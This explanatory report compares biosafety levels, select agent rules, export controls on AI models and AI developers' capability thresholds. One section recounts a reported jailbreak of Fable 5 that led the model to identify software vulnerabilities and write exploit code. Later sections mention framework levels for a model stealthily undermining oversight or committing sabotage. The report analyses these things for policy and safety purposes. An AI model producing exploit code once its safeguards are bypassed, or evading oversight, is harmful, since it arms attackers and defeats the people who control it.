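The US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is a compromise. It keeps the four levels, but its foreword names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. According to Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the editors also removed "should" and "must" to make clear that the manual is advice.

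CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (5th edition, 2009) is advisory, but its foreword acknowledges that legislation and regulation have sometimes made compliance mandatory. A scale designed for flexible judgement can become a legal threshold when lawmakers need a standard to cite.

### The select agent list

The United States also has a legally binding list of select agents, which are organisms and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture maintain the list and enforce its rules through the Federal Select Agent Program.

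Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program unless exempt. The FBI checks the background of each person who will have access. The programme inspects laboratories and approves transfers in advance. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release and have a written biosafety plan, which the programme's *Biosafety Guidance Document* can help them prepare. These duties burden research. They apply because the organism is on the select agent list, so a laboratory can't use a risk assessment to avoid them, as it might to choose BSL-2 over BSL-3.

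The rules allow some exceptions. Michigan State University's *Biosafety and biosecurity manual* has separate guidelines for excluded strains, which the programme has exempted because they are much less dangerous than their relatives, and for permissible amounts of toxins. An investigator can hold up to 1,000 mg of ricin without registering, but only 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin. For toxins, then, the list works partly like the GHS, in that it takes dose into account. Living organisms have no such minimum because they can multiply.

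A list of names works well if everyone can tell what each name refers to, but genetic engineering makes this harder. The regulations cover genetically modified versions of listed organisms and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They don't specify how many changes a virus can undergo before it counts as a different virus. A strain can keep the name of a dangerous virus even after it has been weakened, and an unlisted relative that acquires a dangerous gene can remain unlisted.

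In 2021 the government added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the earlier SARS virus to the list, though SARS-CoV-2 itself is not on it. The new entry covers viruses made by deliberately giving SARS-CoV-2 the genes for the older virus's virulence factors, so coverage depends on how someone made the virus and which genes they used. Regulators can write such entries only for combinations they have thought of.

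Companies synthesize DNA to order from a text file, so a customer could obtain part of a dangerous virus without handling the virus itself. A screener can compare the order with the sequences of listed agents, but even a distant match could be dangerous, and a close one harmless. Scientists still can't reliably predict from a sequence alone how dangerous the resulting organism would be. One proposed response, Biosecurity Data Levels, would grade biological data directly.

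Similarly, a rule that names particular AI models, as the US directive of June 2026 did, leaves open whether it covers their derivatives, which are much easier to make than modified viruses.

### US rules since May 2025

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required research agencies to suspend work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The permanent rules followed in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026.

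The earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent and considers what the research could produce, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains. It prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences":

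- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding, but an independent body must review it first and confirm that it falls outside the ban. Researchers decide whether their own work needs this review and must attest to the answer in writing. The reviewers may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. After a violation, an institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years.

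The main complaint about the policy is that it is vague. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that its wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist quoted in the same report, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. The report also lists 40 projects that have remained suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

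The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the ban could be dangerous. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). He is essentially arguing for managing exposure to hazards, while the policy rests on the view that some hazards are too great to create at all.

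The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The select agent rules also remain in force, so a US laboratory can now be subject both to rules that apply to a list of named agents and to a policy that considers the consequences of the research.

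The ban does not cover purely computational research, including building models and software or using them to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. A White House office will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

NIH is separately rewriting its biosafety guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) presents a draft that would cover all biohazards in biomedical laboratories, modified or not. NIH also asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline compared with biosafety levels, particularly for genetically modified organisms. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the draft would still use risk groups for at least one purpose: deciding when a local biosafety committee needs NIH's approval to lower a project's containment. Committees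 now need that approval for any project. Under the draft, they could decide alone for Risk Group 2 but would still need approval for first requests involving Risk Groups 3 and 4.

### How well does containment work?

Laboratory workers sometimes catch the organisms they study. According to HHS, the US health department, four studies together found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. The true total was higher, because many laboratories chose not to report cases or didn't look for infections without symptoms. ISID's *Guide to Infection Control* (2019) cites an estimate of one to five infections per 1,000 US employees a year but describes the actual incidence as unknown.

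*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3% of the incidents. Of the cases in which a pathogen escaped from the laboratory, 75% involved Risk Group 3, 18.8% Risk Group 2 and 6.6% Risk Group 4. These percentages don't show that BSL-3 laboratories have the highest escape rate, because nobody has counted how many hours people work at each level, and an escape of a milder organism is more likely to go unnoticed.

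High containment has failed at times. The same review describes six laboratory infections with the SARS virus around the end of the 2003 epidemic: one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. The Singapore case is a particular problem for any classification scheme, because precautions based on the vial's label were aimed at the wrong virus. The infected student was working with West Nile virus, and investigators concluded that the laboratory had contaminated the samples with SARS.

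Experience does not guarantee safety either. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) describe nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which laboratories commonly handle at BSL-2, accounted for six of the nine incidents.

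*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts still consider escapes unlikely where regulation and enforcement are strong. They may well be right, but the data are too poor to confirm it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found every earlier list of accidents incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. According to ISID, investigators also can't identify the cause of about half of laboratory infections, so it's hard to know which precaution failed.

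The NIH draft would somewhat improve the record of incidents. Institutions would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to NIH, including potential exposures, and publish all their incident reports online, even the minor ones that stay within the institution. The public currently has to use freedom of information law to get the reports sent to NIH. Calculating a failure rate for each level would also require a record of how much work laboratories do at that level.

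## How do export-control lists treat AI models?

Export controls govern what may leave a country, unlike the select agent rules, which govern who may hold a dangerous organism inside the United States. Most export-controlled items would not harm anyone who handled them. A precision lathe, for example, is on the US list because it can make parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges, and the government doesn't want certain other countries to have one.

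### How a control-list entry works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The regulations include a list of items, each with a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning technical information. Other letters stand for equipment, materials or software. The last three digits identify the entry within its group and roughly indicate why it is listed.

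A company that wants to sell a lathe abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. It compares the lathe with the technical parameters in the entry, such as how accurately the machine can position a tool. A less accurate lathe may fall under a lighter entry or none.
2. It reads the reasons for control, which may include national security, missile technology, nuclear proliferation or regional stability.
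3. It looks up the destination in a chart that has a row for each country and a column for each reason. An item in the lighter of the two national security columns needs a licence for China but not for Japan.
4. It checks for exceptions, such as those for certain replacement parts or for goods going to an allied government.
5. It considers the buyer and the use. Even an item that isn't on the list may need a licence if it is going to a blacklisted company or a weapons programme.

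The third and fifth steps have no counterpart in the GHS, since acid is as corrosive in Tokyo as in Beijing.

The regulations don't apply to information or software that is already published, meaning the public can get it and is free to pass it on. They do apply to some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer who has neither US citizenship nor permanent residence, the transfer counts as an export to India, known as a "deemed export".

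BIS can also impose licence requirements without adding anything to the list. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Export controls sort items by strategic value and destination as well as by danger. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that somebody there will divert them. Companies with US headquarters can receive the same chips in those countries without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.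 The rule also restricts the same chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

### The first entry for model weights

BIS added entry 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with one trillion weights would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example falls short by a factor of about 16. Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies from the United States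 and a group of close allies.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which the entry did not mention. How closely compute tracks ability is a separate question, but the rule had an advantage over any that requires testing, because a developer could tell from its own training records whether a model was covered.

The exclusion for published weights makes more sense as export policy than as a measure of hazard. A licence cannot hold back a file that anyone can already download. But if two developers trained identical models and only one put the weights online, the one that kept them secret would have needed a licence, even though the published model would be open to far more misuse. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter, traces the general exclusion for published software to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

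BIS never enforced 4E091 or any other part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", but the formal rescission came only with the chip rule of November 2026. 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the government first restricted a model in earnest.

### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

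Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. It required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

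According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground obviously justifies applying the ban to Canadians and Danes. The law firm thinks the fear about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

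The trigger was a report from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. As Rozenshtein summarises it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision came from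 the government's own "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and had not needed a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lends this case some support. It states that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so its safeguards are essentially all that keeps the public from using those abilities. A government that hears of a flaw in those safeguards has reason to worry before it knows how serious the flaw is, and ordinary rulemaking would take months.

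Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

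The company later tested older and weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in a signed open letter.

On this incident, the critics seem to have the better evidence. If a cheap older model can write the same exploit, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, and anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison. The government published no technical findings to counter it. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. It leaves open how much more someone else might have extracted with the same technique or a better one, which was presumably what worried the officials.

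The requirement also raised a problem of fairness between competitors. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had judged all models by one standard, and what would have to change for it to lift the requirement. A chemical company whose solvent is placed in a severe hazard category can look up the cut-off and check whether a rival's solvent is also above it, but Anthropic had no cut-off to use for such a comparison.

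In its statement, the company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### Is access to a model an export?

Suppose that a programmer at a French bank asks Fable 5 to check some code, and the answer comes back from a server in the United States. It is far from clear that Anthropic has exported anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

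- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. It could even lock out researchers who might fix the problem.
- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. An answer that helps somebody build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. An answer about French grammar would not.
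- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest basis in past practice.

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that, according to BIS's 2016 explanation, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and potential access to the technology is not one. The French programmer sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

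The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters with the analogy that engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

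The analogy is imperfect, since Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities on a large scale. But this kind of extraction, called distillation, takes far more queries than a bank's programmer would send. The risk of distillation is a reason to limit or monitor bulk use, and does little to justify excluding every foreigner.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might rely on the exclusion for widely disseminated software. But if users never receive the model, as the essay also argues, it is hard to claim that the company has already disseminated it to them.

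An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. The department withdrew the letter a week later. The critics' reading of the existing text looks stronger, but the letter still took a product off the market for 18 days.

The chip rule of November 2026 is more cautious about remote access. It requires a licence for the hardware when the exporter knows that a data centre will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, so BIS didn't have to claim that using the chip remotely is one too.

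### How the US controls ended

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which cited an evaluation of "diversion risks". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports Lutnick's conclusion that "appropriate safeguards are in place".

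Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. A hazard classification would have rated it as more hazardous than Fable 5, or at best equally hazardous, since the underlying model is the same. The order makes sense only if it was based on exposure, because the government knew who the Mythos users were.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, which is a broader aim than fixing the filter.

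The withdrawal letter reserves the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the episode, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of that system. The order also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the order covers. A classified test might work well for officials, but outsiders could not check or predict its results.

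Anthropic concluded that developers and governments lack a common scale for rating jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker gets, which is close to hazard. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability measure how soon the technique is likely to cause harm, which is close to exposure. The proposal doesn't use the words "hazard" and "exposure" itself.

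### China's draft catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), published Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 entries to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these entries, 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. Companies could not export 14 of the technologies at all and would need a licence for the other 26.

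Some of the entries concern danger. The draft prohibits the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricts AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Others concern industrial advantage at least as much as danger. One covers production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. In the ministry's published questions and answers (2026), a spokesperson justified the solar entries by pointing to uses in spaceflight and defence, and promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That policy is sensible for protecting a lead, but a poison stays on a hazard list even after someone invents a stronger one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also places the draft in the context of geopolitical competition with Washington.

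Core model technology would need a licence if it meets any one of three tests. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, these are:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters (the weights)
- a place among the world's top ten in capability

A model can meet one test and not the other. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule of thumb for compute counts only the weights in use. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights that uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens meets the size test, but its training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the compute limit. A model with 500 billion weights, all in use, that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it meets the compute test at a quarter of the size limit.

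The ranking test is the vaguest. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the draft refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency but doesn't identify which rankings count. The ministry's spokesperson said that the scope of the controls is clear and precise and that most entries have specific technical indicators. The ranking test would need to name a leaderboard and a date before a company could apply it with confidence.

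AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, have their own numerical tests. 荣 reports that an agent technology needs a licence if it meets any of these:

| Ability | Scale | Required performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | at least 80% accuracy in breaking it down and 90% success on subtasks |
| Cooperation | at least 60 agents working together at once | at most twice a single agent's time and at least 85% consistency |
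| Tool use | at least 200 outside tools | at least 90% accuracy in choosing tools and 90% success when combining three or more |

A second set of tests covers an agent only if it meets all of them. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents at once, make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. Software for directing drones would fit this description. According to 荣, the tests may also cover the decision-making engines of Chinese systems that play *StarCraft II*, although the games themselves would remain free to export.

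These tests come closer to measuring ability than a count of operations does. They are less demanding than they look, though, because an agent that succeeds on each subtask 90% of the time will finish a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if one failure ruins the whole job. The percentages also depend on which tasks the testers choose. An agent could pass on booking flights and fail on repairing software, so two honest laboratories might well classify it differently.

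A few entries depend on a model's training data rather than its size or ability. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Even a weak model could be listed because of what it might reveal.

### What the Chinese draft leaves out

The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, which is a large exemption for models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects the open versions of the first two to be exempt, leaving only ERNIE 5.0 controlled because its weights are closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit. It ranks in the global top ten, but it is also free to export because anyone can already download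 it.

Future releases get favourable treatment too. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies could obtain automatic licences to open-source their models. The ministry's spokesperson described the procedure as close to immediate export on declaration. So a developer might need a full licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, yet get automatic approval to release it openly. The rules favour open release because China wants to support an open-source ecosystem, whereas a scheme for limiting exposure would not regulate the smaller release more strictly.

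For closed models, the rules depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so foreign customers can keep using a restricted model online. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also unrestricted. Installing the full model on servers abroad requires a licence, but a company may get one automatically if it uses its own overseas cloud. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers.

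Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing quoted in the same report, sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. The draft is thus nearly the opposite of the US letter, which stopped foreigners from using a model that had never left the country.

Since 16 October, the announcement has also required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under a foreign owner. This includes deals that were already under way. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is listed. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The history of Manus, a Chinese agent developer, helps to explain the rule. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited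 the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft catalogue, including its numerical limits.

### Sorting by parameter, by rank or by name

| | 4E091 (US, January 2025) | Letter to Anthropic (US, June 2026) | Draft catalogue (China, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts a general model on the list | compute | its name | compute, size or rank |
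| Sending closed weights abroad | licence, with exceptions for allies | licence | licence, sometimes automatic |
| Foreign use through an API | free | licence | free |
| Weights already public | free | not relevant to these two models | free |
| Who applies the test | the developer | the government | the developer |

A parameter such as compute or size is the easiest of the three to plan around, because developers know it in advance and two engineers with the same records should get about the same answer. But a model above 10²⁶ FLOP will still be above it in ten years, when it may be ordinary, so the list will fill up with old models unless someone keeps raising the threshold. China's draft uses the same figure that BIS chose 21 months earlier.

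A top-ten ranking updates automatically as models improve, because it always has only ten places. That suits a government trying to protect a technological lead, because a lead is relative. It works much less well for controlling hazard, because a model that can write malware can still do so after a competitor overtakes it, and if 15 models can do the same damage, a top ten leaves out five of them. Companies would also find it hard to plan. A Chinese developer might negotiate for months to install its model in a foreign bank's data centre, and whether it needed a licence could depend on what a rival released the week before signing.

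A government can name a model quickly, and can do so in response to evidence that no formula accounted for, such as a new jailbreak. But other developers learn nothing about their own models from the name. Names also go out of date faster for AI products than for pathogens. Ebola virus has had the same name since 1976, while a developer may replace a model within months with a successor that has the same abilities.

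These methods could be used in sequence. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could list them under 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. BIS used that category in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. Entries there lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or moves the item to a permanent entry, so officials who act quickly would later have to explain their concerns or let the control lapse.

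## How do AI developers rank their own models?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had no published rule for how capable a model must be before it needs a licence. Developers do publish capability thresholds for their own models, which describe the abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such thresholds since 2023 and Google DeepMind since 2024. The company that writes the thresholds usually also runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

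### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be covered, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI dropped persuasion from this version because it didn't fit this definition.

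| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
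| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The company must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for Critical models.

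A new model first goes through automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them, order a deeper study or decide that the model has reached one of those tiers. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, so a score doesn't determine the tier the way an LD50 of 200 mg/kg determines a chemical's category. Senior management can reject the group's recommendation.

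The dates in the thresholds are useful because they set a fixed baseline. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen reaches High if it helps much more than the tools of 2021 did, even if many rival models can already do the same. China's top-ten test has no fixed baseline. The safeguards are less firmly fixed than the tier, because OpenAI can relax them if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

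AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the second version clearly better than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that they work. That seems fair, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company judges what is sufficient. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework remains the foundation for a newer document that explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU.

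### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines them as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two levels apply to AI research, one for substantially accelerating progress and one for fully automating a research team's work at a comparable cost.

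Most of these areas have a single level, so the scheme mainly shows whether a model has reached that level rather than grading how hazardous it is. The company also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold hasn't necessarily reached the critical level, but the company then has time to look more closely and prepare safeguards. Few other classification schemes have a similar buffer. Chemical classification, for example, has no "nearly Category 1" label, but it also doesn't have to account for a hazard that can grow with each round of training.

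The framework also includes exploratory levels for a model's ability to undermine human control. They concern whether the model understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to get around basic oversight. These levels still describe what the model could do rather than what it is inclined to do.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't yet much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above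 for later.

The first version of Anthropic's policy used the same number for the model and for its safeguards, much as laboratories have confused risk groups with biosafety levels. In October 2024 Anthropic separated them, using capability thresholds to describe the model and ASL standards to describe the protection it needed, with one standard for deployment and one for security. Anthropic (2026) records these changes, along with its plans for ASL-3 deployment: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

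Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The current text appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists four thresholds:

- giving people with basic technical training significant help in making and using known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential
- replacing the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop new ones
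- working with so much access, trust and independence that sabotage by the model could plausibly make a later catastrophe substantially more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself

The third of these thresholds depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model could cross it because a company gave it access to sensitive systems, even if its weights hadn't changed. Anthropic therefore heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

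For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For the industry, it recommends a "strong argument" from each developer that its models won't cause the catastrophe in question, "rather than AI Safety Levels". Anthropic still uses the old name in places, such as in its promise to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons.

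Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while rivals with weak protections continued, those rivals would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

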